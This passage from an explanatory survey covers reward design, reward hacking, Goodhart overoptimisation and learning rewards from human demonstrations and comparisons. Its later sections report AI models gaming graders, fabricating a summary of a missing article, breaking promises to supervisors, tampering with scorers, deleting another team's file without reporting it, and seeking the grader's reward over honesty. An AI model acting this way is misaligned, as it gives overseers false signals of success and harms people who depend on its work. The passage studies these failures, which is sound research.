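Driving involves many such trade-offs. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, most of them from leading conferences and journals. They studied ten closely, usually with help from the people who wrote them. They used this work to develop eight checks that a designer can run on a reward. Failing any of the first five means the reward has a flaw, and failing any of the last three is a warning.

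| Check | Sign of trouble | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | At least 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| Order of preference | A clearly worse trip has a higher return | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash halfway above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Driving pays even at an unacceptable crash rate | All 9 rewards tolerated more crashes than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would cause |
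| Loopholes | Unwanted behaviour raises the return | Racing cars kept to the centre of the track instead of taking the best line |
| Missing attributes | The reward ignores an outcome that matters | All 10 rewards lacked at least one |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | The designer tunes the reward until the learner does well | All 8 teams that described their process |
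| Incomplete description | The paper omits details such as the discount or time limit | 9 of 10 papers |

The shaping terms included sensible-looking penalties for changing lanes and for leaving the centre of the lane, but a car sometimes has to change lanes to keep away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Knox and colleagues distinguish such terms from costs that belong in the reward, such as fuel. Burning a little more fuel to save time can be the right decision, so the learner should weigh one against the other. Nobody wants lane-keeping for its own sake, so a learner that gives up something else for it makes the trip worse. Potential-based shaping requires keeping shaping terms separate from the true reward, but none of the eight papers with shaping that Knox and colleagues studied closely did this.

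To measure risk tolerance, they compare three trips: one that arrives, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. They then work out how likely the car must be to arrive before setting off has a higher average return than staying parked. Isele and colleagues had trained a car to cross road junctions with a reward of 1 for getting across, −10 for a crash and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes four seconds and that the attempt ends after 20. Without discounting, the returns are:

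- arriving: $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$
- staying parked: $-1$
- crashing halfway: $-10 - 0.1 = -10.1$

If $p$ is the chance of arriving, driving and staying parked are equally good when

$$0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1 - p) = -1$$

which gives $p \approx 0.83$. Under this reward, driving is better than waiting even if the car crashes on nearly one crossing in six. Discounting each step by 0.99 only lowers the acceptable crash rate to about 13%. To accept no more than one crash in 10,000 crossings, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 10 to about 18,000. Few people would arrive at that number by asking themselves how bad a crash is compared with a successful crossing.

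One argument for a small crash penalty is that, with a very large one, a learner that still drives badly would expect less reward from any trip than from staying parked, and it might learn never to drive. Knox and colleagues accept this and suggest starting with a policy that can already drive, or raising the penalty gradually as the driving improves, though they had not tried either method. Both would let the final reward reflect how bad a crash is, which is better than keeping a penalty that only suited a beginner.

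Knox and colleagues found that even progress is awkward to measure. The obvious measure is the share of the route that the car has covered. It gives the same score to a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though passengers would much prefer the second.

### Requirements that nobody writes down

Designers leave many requirements out of the reward because they take them for granted, and notice them only when the learner violates them. Keeping the campus robot out of the flower bed on its route was one such requirement, and keeping passengers calm is another. A driver who brakes late but safely can frighten passengers, but a reward that counts only progress and collisions scores that ride the same as a smooth one.

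*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, which is high when the block sits on top of another. The arm flipped the red block over, which also raised its bottom face. A fuller reward would have required the top face to be above the bottom one and the red block to line up with the blue one, requirements that are obvious once someone has seen the flip.

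The unstated assumption can also be about the environment. In another of their examples, a simulated robot that was meant to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which a fault in the simulated physics made possible. Krakovna and colleagues expect designers to make more such mistakes as tasks become too complex for anyone to consider every detail, and they expect better algorithms to be more likely to find them.

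Widely used benchmarks can also reward the wrong behavior. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examines the rewards for walking and crawling in HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. One script made the robot hop while facing backwards and another made it rock in place, and both earned about as much reward as the best trained policies. Since neither script involved learning, the fault must lie in the rewards. Of 67 trained policies, nine reached at least 75% of the available score, and raters found all nine unnatural.

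A simulated care robot in the same study had to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on the benchmark's reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. Presumably everyone involved would have ruled out using that much force if they had thought of it.

Other unstated requirements are less clear-cut. Two of the researchers rated videos of the policies. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for whether the robot had done the task, but only 0.54 for whether it had done the task naturally. Two raters is a very small sample, but the gap suggests that a designer who tried to write "move naturally" into a reward would first have to decide whose idea of natural to use.

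### Checking a reward before training

The preference measure from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* can reveal some of these mistakes before training. A person who knows the task ranks a few attempts from best to worst, and a program compares this ranking with the order of the attempts' returns. The score runs from −1 when the two orders are opposite to 1 when they are identical.

In the paper's driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise averages 4, so it ranks above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The reward's ranking and people's ranking agree on five of the six possible pairs and disagree on one, which gives a score of $(5 - 1)/6$, or about 0.67. The score is useful because it reveals, without any training, the same fault that Knox and colleagues found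 in published rewards.

The researchers tested the score on 11 practitioners, again with Hungry Thirsty. Each participant saw pairs of finished reward functions and picked the one they thought would train the better policy. They were right 65% of the time from the reward functions alone and 93% of the time with the score, which also made the task feel less demanding. Six of the 11 spent longer on the task without the score and still chose less accurately, so more care would probably not have closed the gap.

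However, choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) acknowledges this and adds a more realistic test, in which 11 practitioners set the weights of a reward from scratch in a more complex environment. It also explains that such experiments are rare because most reward-design tools need a training run for each candidate, which takes far too long for a person to wait.

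The ranking was also easy to obtain in the first study, because Hungry Thirsty has an agreed measure of success that the researchers used in place of a human expert. A car maker would have to get a ranking from passengers, pedestrians and regulators, who may not agree. The attempts also have to be varied enough to include the mistake. If none of the videos show the care robot pressing too hard, the patient's arm will not affect the score.

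## What happens when a flawed reward is optimised harder?

Early training raises the campus robot's proxy reward and also makes it better at delivering parcels. After the easy improvements, the remaining ways to score higher may include some that the designer never wanted. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In reinforcement learning the reward is a target from the first step, so the important question is how hard training can optimise it before the true objective suffers.

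### When is a proxy safe to maximise?

In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that could never mislead. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. The proxy reward may still be equal for two policies whose true rewards differ.

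One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

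That guarantee no longer holds once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both this second proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times out of ten earns 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward, so the worse policy scores higher under the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every pair of reward functions is hackable. When policies are allowed to act at random, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same return and so provides no training signal.

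The proof is easiest to follow for a learner that can toss a weighted coin before each attempt to choose one policy for the whole attempt. Suppose the same policy is best under both rewards, and the same policy is worst. A 70% mix follows the best policy in 70% of attempts and the worst in the rest. Under each reward, every other policy has the same expected reward as some mix. If a policy matches a 60% mix under the true reward but an 80% mix under the proxy, the 70% mix is better than that policy under the true reward and worse under the proxy, so the pair is hackable. To avoid this, every policy must match the same mix under both rewards, which means that both rewards rank all policies the same way.

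Most algorithms randomise at each step instead. The proof for these algorithms treats a return as a weighted sum of visit counts, as Abel and colleagues' algorithm does, but with a separate count for each action in each state. Small changes to a policy can shift the counts in any direction that the environment allows, so if two rewards rank policies differently, some small change will raise the return under one and lower it under the other. This remains true among policies that already score well on the proxy. Useful unhackable pairs of rewards do exist for any finite set of policies, such as the robot's eight fixed cleaning plans.

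The theorem removes a guarantee for designers but does not predict that training will fail. A proxy counts as hackable if switching between even one pair of policies would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, even if the loss is tiny and training would never make that switch. Skalse and colleagues accept that this definition is conservative, and they leave open when a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimisation. They still suggest using learned rewards as aids to training, not as specifications to maximise. Only experiments can show how much true reward a real training run loses.

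### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic experiment in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic that includes some self-driving cars, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies on each proxy and scored those policies with the true reward. Their main measure of optimisation pressure was the size of the policy's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

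| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of flaw | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Wrong weight | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Wrong weight | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Wrong quantity | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed counted only near the merge | Too narrow | Yes, abruptly |
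| COVID-19 | Penalty for harm to health too small | Wrong weight | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Wrong quantity | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Wrong weight | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Wrong quantity | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Wrong quantity | Yes |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, abruptly in four of them. In the clearest case, average speed replaced commuting time as the reward. The learner controls a car that has to join a busy highway from a slip road, and merging makes the cars behind it brake. Small networks learned to merge while slowing those cars only slightly. Larger networks scored higher by stopping the car on the slip road, so that the highway traffic never had to slow down.

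Some invented numbers show why this raises the reward. Suppose nine cars are on the highway, one is waiting to join, and each has a kilometre to travel. If the tenth car merges, all ten average 20 metres per second and arrive in 50 seconds. If it stops, the other nine travel at 25 metres per second and arrive in 40 seconds, and the average speed of all ten rises to 22.5. But the tenth car is still waiting when the simulation ends, say after 600 seconds, so the average journey takes at least 96 seconds, almost twice as long.

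Higher speeds usually mean shorter commutes, so speed looks like a reasonable proxy for commuting time. Pan and colleagues found that most of their proxies were strongly correlated with the true reward, including ones that failed. They call the abrupt falls in true reward phase transitions. These falls are hard to catch by testing a reward on a small neural network first, since in the traffic example that test would have shown the car merging normally.

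The kind of flaw may affect whether a proxy fails. One of the four proxies with a wrong weight failed, compared with three of the four that measured the wrong quantity. A designer who has listed the right outcomes may plausibly be safer than one who has left one out, but eight cases are very few. If the four failures had fallen at random among the eight proxies, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would occur about 24% of the time.

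A "no" in the table also doesn't rule out a flaw, which can still appear when optimisation increases in another way. The Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. Larger networks did not expose this flaw, but with longer training the true reward rose with the proxy at first and then fell. In one traffic task, letting the car choose its acceleration more finely lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

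Some flaws stayed harmless. Pan and colleagues rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and took the game's score as the true reward. Larger networks shot less but flew better, and they earned more points by passing more checkpoints. (Some of the agents did find a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.)

### Where the curve turns

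Pan and colleagues showed that true reward can fall, but not how to predict when. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, looked for a formula by studying reward models for language models. Collecting enough human judgements to draw precise curves would have cost too much, so they replaced the people with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels to serve as proxies.

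They applied optimisation pressure with ordinary reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged, generates $n$ answers to each prompt, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger $n$ means a more thorough search.

To measure how far either method had moved from the original model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If $\pi_0$ is the original policy and $\pi$ the optimised one,

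$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right], \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

Here $y$ is an answer drawn from the optimised policy. A divergence of 2 means a typical answer is about $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as it was under the original model. Best-of-n sampling has a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 for a thousand answers.

With the original model's true score set to zero, these two curves fitted the results:

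$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ is the early gain and $\beta$ is how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the proxy and the method, so their values differ between the two curves.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola with slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so it peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a true score of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, values chosen for easy arithmetic and not taken from the experiments, the peak is at $d = 2.5$. This is a divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. The true score would be 1.18 with 100 answers, 1.25 at the peak, and 1.16 with 60,000 answers. Going from 100 answers to 60,000 would therefore leave the user slightly worse off, even though the proxy score kept rising. The reinforcement learning curve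 peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data led to higher true scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size.

The size of the language model mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true score at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and true scores. This seems to contradict the traffic experiment. One possible reason is that the smallest traffic networks could not carry out the exploit at all, whereas both language models could already write any text the proxy might overrate. But Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes and warn that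 a wider range might show a trend.

Gao and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for moving away from the original model, a common precaution. In their setting, the penalty worked like stopping early. It kept the policy from going as far down the falling part of the curve, but did not raise the true score at any given distance. Replacing the reward model during training looks more promising in theory. If the policy covers the same total distance in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the formula predicts a true score higher by $\beta d \log k$. This assumes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from stage to stage, which they did not test.

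The simplest model of Goodhart's law doesn't explain why the true score falls instead of levelling off. In that model, the proxy equals the true score plus random noise, so picking answers with high proxy scores partly selects for noise that happens to be high. If the true score and the noise both follow a bell curve and vary by the same amount, an answer that the proxy puts 2 points above average has an expected true score only 1 point above average. A higher proxy score still means a better answer on average, so the falling curves need some other explanation, such as errors that are worse for unusual answers.

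The main limitation of Gao and colleagues' experiment is that it used a reward model as the ground truth. Real labellers can prefer an answer that only looks right, and the experiment leaves out the damage this causes. Partly for this reason, Gao and colleagues expect their method to underestimate over-optimisation.

Later practice supports the general pattern, though not the particular formulas. The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided neural reward models when it trained its reasoning model R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the company's researchers' finding that such a model "may suffer from reward hacking in the large-scale reinforcement learning process". They also gave up on scoring each reasoning step with a model, partly because they thought hacking was inevitable there too. R1 relied largely on automatic checks instead, which can also have errors.

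### Do more capable models cheat more?

Pan and colleagues expected that, without countermeasures, reward hacking would become more pronounced as models grew. That prediction can be tested on recent language models, and the result depends on whether "more capable" means more reinforcement learning or a newer and better model.

More reinforcement learning seems to increase hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight tasks in which a model can score well by doing something nobody intended. In one task, the model must summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty. The scoring program checks only that every answer exists and has the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read that program and then made up a summary of the missing article.

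Researchers compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had produced the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The second model exploited the tasks more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a cheating rate of 10% would rise to between 13.2% and 27%. The average rise was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the others. Much of the training had used coding problems, so the models may have learned these habits there.

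Part of the effect may be due to greater competence, because some models without this training could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. Giving a model more time to reason had only a weak effect on cheating, and every model cheated less with more reasoning on at least one task.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, studied what changes during a single training run. They used saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from a run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, where the grader is whatever process scores its output. This differs from reward hacking, because a model can hack by habit, for instance by always skipping difficult tests, without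 any idea of a grader. Nor does a reward-seeking model always hack, since it behaves well whenever it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour.

That makes reward-seeking hard to see, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs:

1. They made two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
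3. They trained the other on documents with these preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

Copies from earlier in the run broke the promise 40% of the time when they believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time when they believed it rewarded honesty. For copies from late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On 14 coding evaluations, the models also sided increasingly with the grader on matters of style, such as which kind of loop to write. Their tendency to side with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European regulation changed much less when the grader wasn't involved.

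*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), an accompanying article, describes a case in which a user asked a copy of the model from late in training for a random odd number. A stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

This is the most direct evidence that longer training on imperfect rewards can make the score itself a language model's goal. Its scope is limited because the trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others, and because OpenAI did not release these copies, which had not yet had any of the training meant to make a model behave well.

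Learning to hack rewards in training may also lead a model to misbehave in other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in 2025 using real production training environments. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite their study as part of the evidence that rewarding hacks can lead a model to sabotage code and oversight, or to pretend to share its developers' aims.

Comparisons between released models give quite different results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cybersecurity puzzles with explicit rules about which systems they may attack. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model sometimes tried to cheat, but more capable models did so neither more nor less often. AISI concludes that the details of training, not just capability, shape this behaviour. This fits the earlier finding from *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement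 Learning* that larger models hacked less.

The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that the testers ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. The Ukrainian site InternetUA gives the figures for Anthropic's and SpaceXAI's models in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

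| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating does not simply rise with capability, since some of the strongest models in the world are at the top of this table. Newer models don't necessarily cheat less either. Gray Swan's reports on Gemini 4 Hydrogen and GPT-6.2 Astra are five days apart, yet Hydrogen cheated more than 20 times as often. The developer's training choices evidently matter a great deal.

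### Better rewards or better conduct?

What counts as cheating is sometimes debatable. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tasks, a model must write code that passes a set of tests, one of which expects a wrong answer. A model that passes all the tests counts as having cheated, but it might have reasoned, as programmers sometimes do, that the user needed the code to pass the tests rather than match the description. In another task, the model is told that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer, which the model could take as an instruction.

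Some cases in the tracker are also unclear. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, without reporting it. The agent could have been taking a shortcut or just been careless. AISI found that models, when asked, described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and it acknowledges that some may have misunderstood the rules.

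This objection weakens comparisons of how dishonest models are, because a capable model may score better partly by guessing more accurately what the tester meant. Whether a model was dishonest or misread its instructions matters less for reward specification. The other team has lost its file either way, and instructions that a model can reasonably misread are themselves a faulty specification.

Hacks are also hard to detect. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspectors and language-model judges can both be unreliable at spotting them, and builds known loopholes into the tasks so that a program can check whether a model has used one. AISI used a language model to search its records and treats its figures as a lower bound.

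Even an accurate low rate would not show that developers now write sound rewards, because a test of this kind leaves a shortcut open and records whether the agent takes it. An agent that doesn't take it has learned to behave well under a flawed specification. Developers work on both the specification and the agent's behaviour. They repair training tasks when they notice a hack, and they write detailed marking guides for the models that act as judges. They can also train a model not to exploit loopholes in general. If that habit carries over to new tasks, it is valuable for scaling, because each new reward can be a little wrong without doing much damage. But the training still has to reward the habit, so somebody must recognise cheating well enough to penalise it.

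Apollo Research asks whether models are becoming aligned or merely better at doing whatever they believe the grader rewards. The two look the same in any test that the model recognises as a test. Højmark and colleagues encountered this problem when they stated a grader's preference in the prompt. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted the code that the user wanted. Changing a model's beliefs through training avoids some of this problem, but the o3 results cannot show what GPT-6.2 Astra has learned. A similar experiment on the newest models, after their safety training, would be much more informative than another low score.

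A cheating rate measured in agents working alone may not hold when they work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, in which agents could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a cheat that the system had accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. One successful exploit of a flawed reward can therefore spread to many agents without further training.

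## Can the reward be learned from people instead?

People can often do a task well, or recognise when someone else has, even if they can't write a formula to score it. A courier who knows the campus could steer the delivery robot along its route, or watch two of its attempts and pick the better one. Reward learning infers a reward function from these demonstrations and comparisons, and ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the robot to maximise it.

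### Learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain a person's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which describes all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. There are always many such rewards. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes, every policy is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere. Any other constant reward also fits if all attempts are the same length, because every policy then receives the same total reward.

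Algorithms therefore need an assumption about how people act. A common one is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of choosing action $a$ is then proportional to $e^{\beta Q(a)}$, where $Q(a)$ is the person's expected return after taking $a$ and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose well.

Under this assumption, the frequency of mistakes can be used to estimate how much better one option is than another. If the courier always steers around the flower bed, the reward for going around could be 1 higher than the reward for driving through it, or 100 higher. If the courier goes around 73% of the time and $\beta$ is 1, the difference is 1, and at 95% it is about 3.

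In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what remains undetermined about a reward even with unlimited data. Demonstrations by a noisily rational person can't rule out two kinds of change to the reward. The first is potential-based shaping, which never changes the best policy. The second moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Neither affects which policy is best if the robot will work where the courier gave the demonstrations.

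The second kind can matter a great deal elsewhere. Suppose that 99% of crossings on a certain road end safely and 1% end in a crash. The true reward is 1 for a safe crossing and −50 for a crash, which averages 0.49. A reward of 0 for a safe crossing and 49 for a crash also averages 0.49, so it fits the courier's behaviour equally well. On a busier road, where 10% of crossings end in a crash, the true reward averages −4.1 and the other averages 4.9. Nothing in the demonstrations rules out the other reward, though a sensible algorithm would probably not choose one so strange.

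Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If an action's outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, the learned reward could give that action any average value. The proof assumes that rewards depend on where an action leads, as they do here. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that demonstrations from sufficiently different environments reduce the ambiguity, so the courier would have to cross several kinds of road.

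### Goals and mistakes

Suppose a courier takes the long way round every morning. They might enjoy the walk or not know about the short cut. A robot that learns from the courier should copy the detour only if the courier enjoys the walk.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone can't determine a person's reward. It splits a person's policy $\pi$ into a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, with $p(R) = \pi$. The planner is whatever turns goals into actions, including the person's biases. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward is. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because a planner of this kind can also account for the new behaviour.

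Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Three useless explanations turn out to be among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to act this way.
- The person wants to take exactly the actions they take, and is perfectly rational.
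- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always picks the worst option.

A realistic explanation would need a longer program because it has to describe human biases in detail, though the researchers argue this informally and do not prove it. Any realistic explanation also has an opposite that is almost as short, in which the person has the opposite goals and acts against them.

They conclude that reward learning needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and that observation can't supply these. People routinely judge one another's motives and often agree, so they must share many such assumptions. Reward learning is therefore still possible under the theorem, but the designer has to provide a model of human error, and any fault in that model ends up in the reward. Noisy rationality is one such model. It allows for occasional slips but not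 for a mistake that someone repeats every day, so under this model the courier appears to prefer the longer route.

### A written reward as evidence

A handwritten reward is also evidence of what someone wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should interpret its reward in light of the environment the designer had in mind.

Suppose the designer tested the campus robot's reward in winter, when the flower beds were empty. The robot would have behaved the same in winter whether the designer valued flowers at nothing or at 50 points each, so the written reward carries no information about flowers. A robot that takes it literally will drive over them in spring. With inverse reward design, the robot instead does the following:

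1. It considers many possible true rewards.
2. For each one, it works out how well the behaviour that the written reward produces would have scored in the winter environment.
3. It gives more weight to the true rewards for which the written reward would have been a good choice, compared with others the designer could have written.
4. In spring, it draws a sample of these likely rewards and takes the route that does best under the worst of them.

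If $\tilde{r}$ is the written reward and $r^*$ a possible true one, the assumption about the designer is

$$P(\tilde{r} \mid r^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta \, J_{r^*}(\pi_{\tilde{r}})\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\tilde{r}}$ is the policy that the written reward produces, $J_{r^*}$ is its average return under the true reward in the designer's environment, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards.

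Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world where the written reward covered dirt, grass and a target, but the test maps also had lava on 5% of their squares. Robots using the method entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. Robots that took the reward literally did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The method's inference became harder because it had to explain behaviour planned from the classifier's labels, using a reward that was a weighted sum of the raw readings.

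The researchers generated the flawed rewards themselves, so the experiment doesn't test the method on real designers' mistakes. The method also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold, as well as bad ones. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) spells out that the method assumes we know both the set of rewards the designer chose from and how the robot turns a reward into behaviour. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to several environments. The designer writes a separate reward for each, and an algorithm treats them as evidence about a single true reward. This is easier for the designer because each reward has to work in only one environment.

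### Learning from comparisons

Some behaviour is too hard for people to demonstrate, such as controlling a robot whose many joints work nothing like a human body. They may still be able to say which of two attempts looks better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turned this into a practical method for large neural networks. Researchers had learned rewards from comparisons before, but only for much simpler behaviour. The method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, later became a standard way to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It repeats four steps:

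1. The policy makes some attempts, and a program cuts them into clips of one or two seconds.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one or calls them equal. If the person can't compare them, the program discards the pair.
3. A reward model learns to predict these choices.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise the reward model's scores, which produces new behaviour to compare.

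The third step uses the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 to turn paired comparisons into scores. If the predicted rewards in two clips add up to $R_1$ and $R_2$, the chance that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

The predicted probability that a person prefers one clip to the other depends only on the difference between the clips' scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the person's choice. For a 73% prediction, the penalty is 0.31 if the person agrees and 1.31 if not. For a chatbot, people usually compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips.

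The method needed little feedback. Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons for each simulated robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so a task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. On the robotics tasks, the policies did nearly as well as ones trained on the true reward, but results on the Atari games were more mixed. In under an hour, the researchers also used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function. They estimated that each Atari game cost about $36 in labour, assuming the US minimum wage, and about $25 in computing.

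Comparisons also resolve the ambiguity in the road example, because a labeller can compare a crash directly with a safe crossing. Skalse and colleagues show that if choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, unlimited comparisons of clips of every length determine the reward for every step that can occur in the environment. If people compare only complete attempts, some potential-based shaping stays undetermined, as does the reward for any step that no attempt can reach. In either case, comparisons from the campus cannot determine the reward for a situation that never arises there.

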